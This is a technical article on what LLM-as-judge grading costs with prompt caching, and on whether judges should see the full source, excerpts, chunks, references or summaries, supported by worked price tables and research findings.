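Caching cuts the 200-call bill by 93%. Cache reads make up about two-thirds of the remaining bill because the calls read 30 million tokens from the cache, even though each token is billed at a twentieth of the full price. If the five-minute cache might expire during the run, a one-hour cache write adds only 45 cents.

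Caching cuts the extra cost of giving each criterion its own call from $109 to $6, or about 3 cents for each extra call. A team that suspects the judge is less accurate when it answers ten questions at once can then afford to separate them, or at least to run both versions and compare the verdicts with human labels. Separate calls still cost about three times as much as combined ones. For 1,000 sources with 20 summaries each, they cost $9,120 rather than $3,000.

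Other designs that need many calls also become cheaper. These are the designs priced earlier, with the same source and judge.

| Design | Calls | No caching | Cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per output and criterion, run three times | 600 | $367 | $26 |
| One call per claim, 30 claims per output | 600 | $365 | $24 |
| Every pair of outputs in both orders, one overall criterion | 380 | $234 | $18 |
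| Every pair in both orders, ten criteria in separate calls | 3,800 | $2,341 | $176 |

With caching, checking every claim separately costs less than twice as much as the uncached run with ten criteria per call. Pairwise grading benefits slightly less than the other designs because each call contains two summaries outside the cached prefix.

Caching lowers the cost of rereading the source but not the cost of the judge's output, which becomes a much larger share of the bill. At 2,000 tokens per criterion, reasoning would add $8 to either run, bringing the 200-call run to about $17, nearly half of it for reasoning, and the 20-call run to $11. Lowering the effort setting may then save more than any further reduction in reading costs.

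Caching also narrows the price gap between some judges. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for ordinary input and output, but cache reads cost $0.20 per million tokens on both. Caching cuts the cost of the 200 calls on Fable from $245 to $12.27, only about a third more than the cached cost on Opus. On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cost falls from $9.16 to $0.39 at the prices that Artificial Analysis lists for DeepSeek's own service. Flash without caching costs about as much as Opus with it. All these figures assume the same token counts for every model.

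Anthropic applies the batch discount on top of the cache prices, so the 200 calls could cost as little as $4.56 in a batch if every cache read still succeeded. The two discounts don't combine everywhere. Google Cloud lists a batch price for cached input to Gemini 4 Argon but none for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Caching doesn't avoid the higher rates charged for long prompts. Anthropic counts cached tokens towards Claude Haiku 5.5's 100,000-token threshold, so reading the 150,000-token source from the cache costs $0.05 per million tokens instead of $0.01. Caching still cuts the cost of the 200 calls from $15.30 to $1.89.

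The savings depend on how much of each prompt the calls share. OpenAI gives the example of a judge that checks chatbot conversations for signs of user satisfaction. Its calls share a rubric and some labelled examples, but each call contains a different conversation. In one deployment of this kind, about 70% of the input tokens came from the cache. For the 200 calls that share a long source, that share could reach 98.5%.

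### When caching saves nothing

If each source gets only one call, caching makes that call more expensive, because writing to the cache costs extra and the cached text is never reused. Suppose a team has 500 contracts of 100,000 tokens each and asks GPT-6.2 Sol all its questions about each contract in a single call. Reading the contracts costs $100 at the ordinary price and $125 if they are written to the cache.

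A team could pay the extra $25 without noticing, because OpenAI turns caching on by default and normally stores the prompt up to the end of the latest message. To avoid the write charge, the developer has to switch to explicit mode and set no cache breakpoints, which mark where the stored part of a prompt ends. Anthropic's models use caching only if the developer asks for it. Google's implicit caching is on by default but has no surcharge yet. That may change for Neon and Hydrogen in January, if the new write price applies to implicit caching too.

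Caching also fails to save money when the gaps between calls are longer than the cache's lifetime. Suppose a company grades answers about one manual as users ask for them, once an hour, ten times in a working day. OpenAI's 30-minute cache would expire between calls, so every call would write the manual to the cache again, and the ten calls would cost as much as 12.5 uncached readings instead of 10. With the 12-hour cache, they would cost 2.5 + 9 × 0.1, or 3.4 readings.

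More often, calls come in groups. A team may run a few trial calls, spend an hour reading the verdicts and then run the rest. If n calls come in m groups and the cache expires between groups, the source costs

m × w + (n − m)r

With r at 0.1, each extra group adds 1.15 readings to the cost at OpenAI's 30-minute price. The 12-hour write costs 1.25 readings more than the 30-minute one, so it is slightly more expensive for two groups and cheaper for three or more. Anthropic's one-hour write costs only 0.75 readings more than its five-minute write, so it is cheaper even for two groups, provided the cache lasts until the second one.

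The shorter lifetime is often enough when calls come at regular intervals. Each read of OpenAI's 30-minute cache keeps it available for at least another 30 minutes, so a call every 20 minutes would keep the source cached all day with a single write. Reads don't restart the 12-hour period. A single expiry also adds little to the cost of a large run. On Opus 5.5, writing the source a second time would add 72 cents to the $9.12.

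A source can also be too short to cache. The minimum prefix is 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards. For implicit caching, Google's minimum is 2,048 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and 4,096 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A 2,500-token document would qualify with OpenAI but not with Gemini 3.8 Flash, unless at least 1,600 tokens of shared instructions were cached with it.

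## Arranging the calls so that the cache is used

The 200 cached calls on Opus 5.5 cost $9.12 only if every call after the first reads the source from the cache. That depends on how the team builds its prompts and when it sends them.

### The order of the prompt

A call can reuse only the start of an earlier prompt, so the text that all the calls share has to come first. For grading, the order is:

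1. the fixed instructions, such as the definition of "unsupported"
2. the source
3. the output under review
4. the criterion

The cache breakpoint goes at the end of the source. Anthropic assembles each prompt in a fixed order: tool definitions, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then the messages. The source is safest in the system prompt because adding an image anywhere in the prompt invalidates the cached messages but not the cached system prompt. This matters if some of the reports under review contain charts. OpenAI doesn't accept a breakpoint in its top-level instructions field, so the source has to go in a message when using its models.

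Both companies also have an automatic mode that puts the breakpoint at the end of the prompt. This suits a chat, where each prompt repeats the previous one and adds to it. In a grading run every prompt ends differently, so the team pays to store 200 prefixes that no other call can match. The run would cost $152.70 on Opus 5.5, compared with $122.40 without caching. It would cost about $76 on GPT-6.2 Sol, where the automatic mode is the default, compared with $61 without caching and less than $8 with a breakpoint after the source.

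One developer had this problem in July 2026 with an application that put a 40,000-token data catalogue before each user's question. *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026), the developer's report on OpenAI's forum, shows that GPT-5.6 Sol read the catalogue from the cache when the whole prompt was repeated, but when the question changed, it read nothing from the cache and wrote the full prompt to it again. OpenAI's support staff pointed the developer to the new caching rules, and an explicit breakpoint after the shared text fixed the problem.

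### When to send the calls

An Anthropic cache entry becomes available only once the first response begins. If a team sends 20 calls at once, all 20 miss the cache and write the source to it, which raises the bill for the run from $9.12 to $22.80. Sending all 200 at once could raise it to $152.40. It is better to send one call, wait for its response to begin, and then send the rest in parallel.

Both companies also offer a warm-up request that fills the cache without generating an answer. A grading run rarely needs one, since the first real call also fills the cache and returns a verdict. Anthropic's warm-up request can't specify a structured output format, which many judges use. Leaving the format out of the warm-up alone may not work, because Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* lists it among the settings that affect the prompt, so the real calls might not match the warm-up.

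With many sources, the team should make all the calls for one source before starting the next. A script that instead cycles through 500 sources at one call per second returns to each source after more than eight minutes. Anthropic's five-minute cache would have expired by then, so every call would be a cache write.

Those five minutes run from the start of a request, not from the end of its response. If a judge takes four minutes to reason and answer, the next call has to start within about a minute of the answer finishing. The one-hour lifetime is safer for slow judges.

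Sending calls too quickly can also cause misses. OpenAI keeps cached states on individual machines, and when traffic exceeds about 15 requests a minute, it may send some requests to machines that don't hold the source. At 15 requests a minute, the 200 calls take about 13 minutes, well within the 30-minute lifetime. A rerouted call might be slower without costing more, because OpenAI's guide says that the lifetime determines which calls qualify for the read price but doesn't guarantee that they reuse the stored states.

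### Using more than one breakpoint

When a judge answers ten criteria about the same summary in separate calls, those calls share the summary as well as the source. A second breakpoint after the summary lets nine of the ten read both from the cache. The calls then go out in three waves:

- one call, which writes the source and the first summary
- the first criterion for each of the other 19 summaries, which writes those summaries
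- the remaining 180 calls, which only read

For 1,000-token summaries, this saves 66 cents of the $9.12, which may not justify the extra code. With 10,000-token reports, it would cut the bill from $16.32 to $9.68. Putting the criterion before the summary and caching the criterion instead would save only 36 cents in the original example, because the criteria are shorter than the summaries.

When a pairwise judge sees each pair in both orders, the prompts "source, A, B" and "source, B, A" match only up to the end of the source, so both calls can use the same cached copy of it. Each summary comes first in 19 of the 380 calls, once against each of the others. A breakpoint after the first summary would let those 19 calls share that summary's cached text too, which would save about $1.35 of the $18.

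Both companies allow up to four breakpoints per request.

### What silently breaks reuse

| Difference between calls | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A timestamp or "item 37 of 200" above the source | Move it below the breakpoint or delete it |
| The output comes before the source | Put the source first |
| Tools added, removed or reordered | Send the same list in the same order |
| Reasoning effort or output format | Group calls by setting and expect one write for each |
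| The model, perhaps because a router or fallback switched it | Fix the model and check which one replied |
| Standard speed in some calls, fast mode in others | Use one speed for the whole run |

On GPT-6 models and some Claude models, a developer can change the effort setting in a message near the end of the prompt, which leaves the cached source usable. A panel of three judge models needs three cache writes, because each model has its own cache. Anthropic also separates caches by workspace, so a trial run in one workspace doesn't fill the cache for another.

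Editing the shared text has the same effect as a timestamp. If a script trims the source differently for each output, the cache can reuse only the text before the first cut. *Context Has a Price* (2026) measured a similar effect in coding agents, models that work through programming tasks over many calls. With cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, continually masking older parts of the history cost about 87% more than leaving it unchanged.

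These faults are easy to miss because the judge still returns normal verdicts. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular open-source agent programs and found 120 merged code changes that fixed a caching fault. In 108 cases, the fault had produced no error. Most of these silent faults wasted money or time, and 22 made the program misreport its cache use.

The most common cause, with 37 cases, was code that turned caching on only for certain model names, so a new or renamed model ran without it. Another 13 faults came from a changing value in the prefix. PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about private documents, had this fault because its system prompt started with the time to a fraction of a second. Its developers shortened this to the date, so the prefix now changes once a day. In ten other cases, programs wrote the same data differently from call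 to call, for example by listing the fields in a different order.

Zhang and colleagues counted only faults that someone had noticed and fixed, so their figures don't measure how common such faults are. Their detection tool found 32 more in 571 other projects, but it can't catch faults that appear only when successive prompts are compared. All of these projects are agent software, which keeps adding to a long conversation. A grading script sends separate prompts and can go wrong in fewer ways, but it can still contain a timestamp or an outdated list of model names.

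### Reading the usage figures

Each response includes the number of tokens the call wrote to the cache and the number it read from it. These are the figures for the 200-call example when caching works as intended.

| | First call | Each later call | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to cache | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| Read from cache | 0 | 150,000 | 29,850,000 |
| Ordinary input | 1,500 | 1,500 | 300,000 |
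| Share read from cache | 0% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

The share is the number of tokens read from the cache divided by all input tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic define `input_tokens` differently. For OpenAI it is the total, so the share is `cached_tokens` divided by `input_tokens`. For Anthropic it covers only the text after the last breakpoint, so the total is the sum of `input_tokens`, `cache_read_input_tokens` and `cache_creation_input_tokens`. Using OpenAI's formula on Anthropic's figures for a later call would give a share of 10,000%.

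The share can be high even when money is being wasted. If 20 of the 200 calls write the source to the cache, the share is 89%, but the bill is two and a half times as high as it should be. The number of tokens written is a better warning sign, because it should be close to the length of the source.

If a call misses the cache unexpectedly, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a tool that compares it with an earlier call. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* explains how to submit the ID of an earlier response and get back a reason for the miss, such as changed tools or changed input. Anthropic's tool works only if the developer turned it on for both requests. If it finds no difference and the call still read nothing from the cache, the entry had expired or the prefix was too short to cache. Both tools report only the first difference, so the developer has to fix it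 and run the comparison again to find any others.

### Combining caching with batches

The team can't control the order of calls in a batch. Anthropic's *Batch processing* says that batch requests may run at the same time and in any order, so Anthropic doesn't guarantee cache hits. Customers typically see hit rates of 30% to 98%.

At the low end of that range, most of the benefit of caching is lost. If the hit rate is the share of calls that read the source from the cache, the 200 calls on Opus 5.5 would cost as follows.

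| Arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Batch, no caching | $61.20 |
| Batch, 30% hit rate | $54.60 |
| Ordinary calls, first one sent alone | $9.12 |
| Batch, 98% hit rate | $5.64 |

The batch is cheaper than well-ordered ordinary calls only if its cache hit rate is above about 93%. For a single long source, ordinary calls are safer and finish sooner. A batch makes more sense when each source gets only one call, because there is nothing to reuse.

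Anthropic recommends putting identical breakpoints in every request and sending a steady stream of requests, so that the five-minute cache doesn't expire. It also limits a batch to 256 megabytes. Every request contains the full text of the source, about 600 kilobytes here, so a batch holds roughly 425 requests. Checking every claim separately would take 600 requests, or two batches.

### Savings measured in practice

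In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested caching on agents that searched the web to answer research questions. They gave four models a 10,000-token system prompt and ran 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching method. For the uncached baseline, they put a random identifier at the very start of the prompt, which prevents caching just as a timestamp there would. The best caching method for each model cut costs by 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46% for GPT-4o, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80% for GPT-5.2.

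Caching saved more money when prompts were longer. With a 50,000-token system prompt, it cut the cost of a session by 89% on GPT-5.2 and 88% on Sonnet 4.5. Caching everything, including search results that no other session would use, saved about as much money as caching only the system prompt. But it made GPT-4o almost 9% slower to start answering, whereas caching only the system prompt made it 31% faster.

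These results come from agent sessions, not grading runs, and exclude the cost of the warm-up calls that filled the cache. At 50,000 tokens, they are still close to the 93% saving calculated for the 200-call example, whose shared text is three times as long.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports cache use during actual grading. The LLMs judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, but the texts were short, such as essays and chatbot replies. With one criterion per call, GPT-5.6 Luna read 79.7% of its prompt tokens from the cache and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read 67.5%. With the whole rubric in one call, the shares were 72.0% and 57.6%. No cached tokens were reported for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

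The judges reused only the repeated instructions from the cache, not the texts. Luna's calls were also billed at the higher write price for each text, probably because OpenAI's automatic mode put the breakpoint at the end of the prompt. Caching the texts therefore wasted money, which the share of nearly 80% doesn't show. For long sources, the expected savings are still mostly calculated rather than measured, and a team's own usage figures are better evidence than either study.

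### Does it matter that the question comes last?

Reusing stored states doesn't affect the quality of a verdict, but putting the source before the criterion, as caching requires, might. A model processes text from start to end, so the criterion can influence how it processes the source only if the criterion comes first.

There seems to be no direct test of this with judges and long sources. In one task from *MGAL* (2026), a long-document benchmark, models choose the missing sentences for blanks throughout a document. Moving the instructions and answer options from the end to the beginning or middle improved accuracy for nearby blanks and reduced it for distant ones. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) placed one relevant Wikipedia page among irrelevant ones and found that, in longer inputs, accuracy fell when the relevant page came earlier. A judge that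 gets its question last may therefore be least accurate on evidence near the start of the source. Putting the question first might only shift the problem to evidence near the end.

Repeating the question may help. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on questions about images was 85.9% with the question first, 83.9% with it last and 90.1% with it repeated. For a Qwen3 model the three figures were within about one point of each other. The test was small and didn't involve long documents.

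A grading run can imitate this by including the whole rubric in the fixed instructions and repeating one criterion at the end. The prefix is still the same for every call, and the extra 5,000 tokens add about 22 cents to the 200-call run. But every call then contains all ten criteria, and the other nine may interfere with the judge's assessment of the one being graded.

Putting the criterion first is also affordable when there are many outputs per source. With the order "criterion, source, output", the 20 calls for each criterion share a prefix, so the run needs ten cache writes instead of one and costs $15.24 instead of $9.12. A team could grade all 20 summaries in both orders for about $24 and see which order's verdicts agree better with its human labels.

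## Deciding how much of the source the judge should see

Even with caching, $6.72 of the $9.12 for the 200-call example pays for writing the source to the cache and reading it back. A team could cut this cost by replacing the source with a few passages retrieved for each claim, a summary, or a reference answer (one already known to be good), or by showing the judge only the output. Each of these options can change the verdicts, and retrieving passages can cost more than caching the whole source.

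### Judging with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues, all at the company Hosho, gave the same judges the same prompts with and without the source. Their main test used 1,100 human-labelled claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven fact-checking datasets. Without the source, the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was between 0.565 and 0.587, a little better than chance. With the source, it was between 0.775 and 0.795. Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Flash, but Opus without the source did much worse than Flash with it.

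Without the source, the judge also wrongly rejected 43% of the supported claims, compared with 15% when it had the source. On FRANK, a set of news summaries with a human label for each sentence, Flash without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences but caught slightly fewer errors.

False alarms do more damage when a model revises its answers in response to them. In one test, a judge saw questions and answers but not the source, and another model rewrote its answers to satisfy the judge. The share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback lowered the share to 74%. When the judge had the source, the share rose by about 1 point with Flash as the judge and 16 points with Haiku.

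The source hardly helped on one task, judging the summaries in HaluEval, a set of paired correct and hallucinated outputs. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, a difference that could be chance. Kumar and colleagues call this task long-document summarisation and suggest that the judge couldn't use a source of that length. If so, a source of 150,000 tokens might help even less.

Length is probably not the whole explanation. HaluEval took these documents from CNN and Daily Mail stories, which average under 1,000 words, but the source helped a lot on FRANK, which also consists of news summaries. HaluEval's flawed summaries may be easier to spot without the article, since the judge scored 0.689 there before seeing the source, compared with 0.565 on FRANK.

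Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 predictive clauses before the runs and tested 81 of them. Fifty went in the predicted direction, and 32 met the threshold they had set. The large differences they predicted between judging with and without the source were mostly confirmed, but most of the numerical predictions drawn from their theory failed. The general findings are therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

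### A reference answer in place of the source

Many test sets include a reference answer, which is much shorter than the source and can be shown to the judge instead. Kumar and colleagues tried this on 310 of the FRANK summaries, using a human-written summary of each article as the reference.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
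| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article and reference | 0.618 | 70% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |

The reference did not help on its own and did harm when added to the article. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that were wrong, rose from 0.544 to 0.739 when the judge was given the article. Adding the reference lowered it to 0.579, erasing 82% of the gain.

The likely reason is that two good summaries of the same article can include different facts. If a correct sentence has no counterpart in the reference, the judge may call it unsupported even though the article supports it. Comparing two short texts may also be easier than searching an article, which would explain why the judge seemed to rely on the reference when it was given both the reference and the article. The result held in three runs, but all three used the same dataset and judge.

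References work better when a question has a single right answer. On HaluEval's factual questions, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the source nor the reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage over the source comes from correct answers that repeat the reference. The judge caught 88% of hallucinated answers with the reference and 85% with the source. A reference can therefore replace the lease when the judge is checking the monthly rent, but not when it is grading a summary of the lease.

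### Retrieving the relevant passages

In retrieval, a program splits the source into passages, scores each one for similarity to a claim and gives the judge the few that score highest. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the errors in answers based on retrieved passages. They showed the judge only the three source sentences most similar to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source.

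That figure overstates how well the excerpt worked, because recall barely depended on the evidence. When the judge saw the source without those key sentences, it still found 87% of the errors, but its false alarms nearly tripled. False alarms are therefore the better test of the excerpt. The judge raised 3.73 per error-free answer with the excerpt and 3.36 with the full source, so the excerpt did almost as well on that measure too.

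The sources were short. The paper gives no lengths in tokens, but if three sentences are 11% of a source, the source has about 27 sentences, or perhaps 700 tokens. A 150,000-token source has about 6,000 sentences, so the right three are much harder to find. It is also unclear how the excerpt should grow with the source. If a claim always needs about three sentences, 0.05% of the long source would be enough, but keeping the excerpt at 11% would make it 16,500 tokens long.

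Adding irrelevant documents lowered recall modestly, from 92.3% with none to 90.3% with two, 88.7% with five and 87.3% with ten. Even with ten extra documents, the judge's input was probably less than 10,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how well it would perform with 150,000.

When the judge received the source for a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. A retriever that often picks the wrong passages could therefore make a judge less reliable than it would be with no source.

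Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint is an inexpensive improvement that works with or without retrieval. It cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered recall by only half a point. The sentence numbers are the same in every call, so they don't interfere with caching.

Kumar and colleagues also replaced the judge with a small entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another. The model linked each claim to the source sentences that supported or contradicted it. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 92.7% of the errors with 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, while the language model found 91.5% with 7.5 false alarms. On 200 pairs of HaluEval summaries, it flagged 96% of the hallucinated ones but also 92% of the correct ones, because it treated paraphrases as unsupported. Most summaries paraphrase their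 source, so this method suits them poorly.

### What retrieval misses

Like any method that checks an output's claims, retrieval can't find what the output left out. If a summary never mentions the lease's break clause, none of its claims will lead the retriever to that clause.

A judge that has the whole source can still overlook an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, gives an example in which a judge approved a note that was missing a fact when asked for one overall verdict. Checking each fact in turn revealed the omission. The study cites earlier work in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which suggests that the weakness is specific to machine judges.

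A check for omissions has to start from the source. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) trained a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. The program learned which sentences of a patient's record clinicians tend to include, and it lists the important ones that a new summary doesn't cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that clinicians confirmed were meaningful, while a pipeline of language models found 3.3.

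Few teams have an archive of past summaries to learn from. A simpler option is to have a model list the important facts in the source once, then check every output against the list instead of the source. For the 20 summaries in the worked example, a 2,000-token list of 40 facts would cost about 64 cents to write, and checking the summaries would cost another 76 cents. Any fact missing from the list would go unchecked, so a person should read the list before the checking starts.

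*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests for omissions by changing a fact in the source and measuring whether a model then assigns the summary a lower probability. If the probability doesn't change, the summary probably didn't use that fact. The method became much less accurate when the source was reworded without changing its meaning. It also takes a lot of compute for long sources, because each altered fact invalidates the cached prefix.

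Claims with no evidence cause a different problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared searching a small, hand-selected set of evidence with searching a full collection. The table shows how many claims the system judged correctly on two datasets.

| Claims | Selected evidence | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, with evidence | 57 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| FEVER, not enough evidence | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
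| FEVER 2.0, with evidence | 44 of 62 | 45 of 62 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough evidence | 25 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

A search usually returns something even when nothing in the collection supports or refutes the claim, and the system may then mistake a similar passage for evidence. The annotators may also have missed evidence about some of these claims in the full collection. The result is still worrying for anyone grading summaries, because claims that a model invents also have no evidence in the source.

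Some claims depend on several passages. For example, "The tenant missed three payments" may rest on three letters in different parts of a court file. If the retriever finds only two, the judge may reject a correct claim. Giving the judge the whole document doesn't fully solve this. In *DocScope* (2026), which tests models on questions about long documents, models were less accurate when the relevant pages were far apart or formed several separate groups.

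Common fact-checking datasets rarely test whether a judge can combine evidence from more than one place. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed about 24,100 explanations of verdicts on LLM-AggreFact claims and found that most only located a passage and matched it to the claim, while few combined several pieces of evidence. A judge's score on LLM-AggreFact is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the three letters.

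The case for showing the judge the whole source is clearest when an output claims that something is absent, such as "the lease has no break clause", because an excerpt can't rule out a break clause elsewhere in the lease.

### Reading the source in chunks

A judge can also read the whole source in separate pieces. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) tests this on LongFormFact, a benchmark the paper introduces, which combines eight datasets of human-labelled summaries. Average source length ranges from 767 to 7,644 words across the datasets.

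Splitting the source produces several verdicts on each summary sentence, which then have to be merged. Let M(dᵢ, sⱼ) be 1 if chunk i supports sentence j and 0 if it doesn't. The best merging rule they found takes the maximum over the chunks and then the average over the m sentences:

score = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ M(dᵢ, sⱼ)

A sentence passes if at least one chunk supports it, so its score is the maximum across chunks. Taking the minimum would require every chunk to support it, so a correct sentence about the rent would fail because the section on repairs doesn't mention rent. Taking the mean would penalise any sentence that draws on only one section.

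These are the results for GPT-4o, averaged over the eight datasets.

| What GPT-4o read | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole source | 64.1% |
| Chunks, maximum | 63.3% |
| Chunks, mean | 59.9% |
| Chunks, minimum | 57.8% |

On average, the difference between the whole source and the best chunk method is small, and neither did very well. The differences on individual datasets are larger. Three datasets keep each source in one piece, so they don't test chunking. Reading the whole source was better by 2.0 to 4.4 points on four of the other five, and worse by 7.8 points on MultiNews.

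Where the source is split also affects performance. MiniCheck, a smaller fact-checking model, scored 63.3% when chunks followed document or section boundaries and 59.6% when they had a fixed length. For a lease, this would mean splitting between clauses rather than every 2,000 tokens.

Wan and colleagues recommend having the judge score each chunk of the source separately and keeping the highest score, even though giving it the whole source scored slightly higher. Reordering the documents changed GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 7.8 points on one dataset. Accuracy was lowest, on average, when the most relevant document was in the middle. Judging each document separately avoids this effect.

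The maximum rule can reject correct claims and pass false ones. If a correct claim combines the rent in one chunk with a service charge in another, neither chunk fully supports it, so the judge rejects it. If clause 4 allows subletting but a later amendment forbids it, the chunk with clause 4 supports the false claim "the tenant may sublet", and the rule ignores the chunk that contradicts it. A separate label for contradictions would help, as long as the judge can tell which clause overrides the other.

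Chunking also raises the cost. Splitting the source in the worked example into ten chunks turns 200 calls into 2,000 and raises the bill from $9.12 to $30.72. Cached reading still costs $6.72 in total, but the judge has to read each output and criterion ten times and write ten times as many verdicts.

### Summarising the source

In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) replaced documents with summaries of about 80 or 120 tokens. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B how relevant each document was to a search query, and compared the answers with human labels from three collections.

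GPT-4o agreed with people about equally well whether it judged full documents or summaries. On the largest collection, its weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.493 with both the full documents and the 80-token summaries. It also ranked search systems much as people did, with Kendall correlations above 0.9 for the summaries. Using summaries reduced the cost of judging the largest collection from $35.10 to $22.50.

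Llama's labels were less stable. On one collection, it labeled 54% of documents irrelevant when given the full text, 30% when given 80-token summaries, and 63% when given 120-token summaries. Humans labeled 68% irrelevant. A summary that works for one judge may not work for another.

These findings don't carry over easily to checking facts. A short summary can show that a document is about subletting but omit whether the landlord must consent in writing. The documents were also short, averaging about 363 tokens in the largest collection. Cutting 363 tokens to 80 keeps more than a fifth of the text, whereas a 5,000-token summary of a 150,000-token source keeps a thirtieth. A judge that sees only the summary may reject correct claims about anything left out and accept claims that repeat the summary's mistakes.

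In a test closer to fact-checking, Kumar and colleagues asked the judge to restate the source before grading HaluEval summaries. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful. The judge still had the original text, so a summary that replaces the source could do more harm.

### Excerpts against a cached source

Giving the judge an 11% excerpt can cost more than giving it the whole source from cache. In the 200-call example, 11% of the source is 16,500 tokens. If every call gets a newly chosen excerpt, the judge reads 3.3 million source tokens at full price. This costs $13.20, nearly twice the $6.72 for the cached source.

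These are the totals on Opus 5.5, including outputs, criteria and verdicts but not the cost of searching for passages.

| What the judge sees | Cost of 200 calls |
|---|---|
| Output and criterion only | $2.40 |
| A 5,000-token summary of the source, cached | $3.32 |
| One 11% excerpt per output, cached for its ten criteria | $4.64 |
| Whole source, cached | $9.12 |
| A new 11% excerpt in every call | $15.60 |
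| Whole source, not cached | $122.40 |

The summary figure includes 70 cents for Opus to read the source and write the summary. In the third row, the team chooses one excerpt for each output and uses it for all ten criteria, so the run has 20 cache writes and 180 cache reads. This costs about half as much as caching the whole source, but the excerpt has to contain the evidence for every criterion. An excerpt of a few sentences is too short to cache, since Anthropic's minimum for Opus 5.5 is 512 tokens.

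The comparison between new excerpts and a cached source follows from the prices. Let f be the excerpt's share of the source, and let w and r be the cache write and read multipliers. Over n calls, new excerpts are cheaper if

f < (w + (n − 1)r) / n

As the number of calls grows, the right-hand side approaches r, the cache-read multiplier. With many calls, uncached excerpts therefore save money only if their share of the source is below roughly r. The table gives the exact limits for w = 1.25.

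| Calls per source | r = 0.1 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.5% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| 20 | 15.8% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| 200 | 10.6% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

Opus 5.5 is in the middle column. At 200 calls, an excerpt has to be shorter than about 8,400 tokens to save money. At 20 calls, with all ten criteria in each, the limit is exactly 11% of the source, so excerpts of that length and the cached source both cost $3.00.

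Passages for a single claim can easily be short enough to cost less than the cached source. If each of the 600 claims in the 20 summaries gets its own call with 2,000 tokens of retrieved text, or 1.3% of the source, the run costs about $10, compared with $24 for the cached source. Retrieval saves about $14 but handles omissions, scattered evidence and unsupported claims badly.

The limits assume that every call after the first finds the source in the cache. Song (2026), in *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression*, gives a formula that allows for misses. A cached source is cheaper than a new excerpt in each call only if the hit rate is above

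(w − f) / (w − r)

For an 11% excerpt on Opus 5.5, the break-even cache hit rate is 1.14 / 1.20, or 95%. If more than ten of the 200 calls miss the cache, excerpts are cheaper than the full document. Cache hits aren't guaranteed in a batch, so excerpts are often the safer choice for the budget.

Song also measured the costs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where r is 0.1, using four documents of about 12,000 to 25,000 tokens and ten questions for each. Sending new excerpts for each question cost more than reusing the cached document when the excerpts kept at least a quarter of the text, and slightly less when they kept a sixth. This agrees with the 21.5% limit in the table.

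Shortening the document once and caching the shortened version was the cheapest method in every case. It cost an average of 0.7 cents per question, compared with 1.4 cents for the full document with caching, 2.4 cents for new excerpts and 7.4 cents for the full document without caching. However, a language model rated its answers lower, with a mean quality score of 0.66 compared with 0.75 for the cached full document. When the documents were only halved, the scores were within 0.04 of each other.

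The loss may be more serious for a judge than for a model answering general questions, because one deleted sentence can make a correct claim look unsupported. On Opus 5.5, caching a version of the source a third as long would cut the cost of the 200-call example by $4.48, to about $4.64. That is a small saving for one source, but a team with 1,000 sources would save about $4,500.

Shortening a source too much can also raise the cost, because short texts may miss the cache. In Song's tests, calls after the first always hit the cache for texts of 4,000 tokens or more, but a text of about 2,000 tokens hit it only 83% of the time over 30 calls. Shortening one document from 4,067 to 3,119 tokens raised the cost per question from 0.57 to 1.01 cents. These measurements are from May 2026 and cover only one model, so the threshold may differ elsewhere.

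Excerpts can also prevent caching of other shared text. In Song's test with customer-service agents, shortening the instructions differently for each task made the run 40% more expensive than not shortening them.

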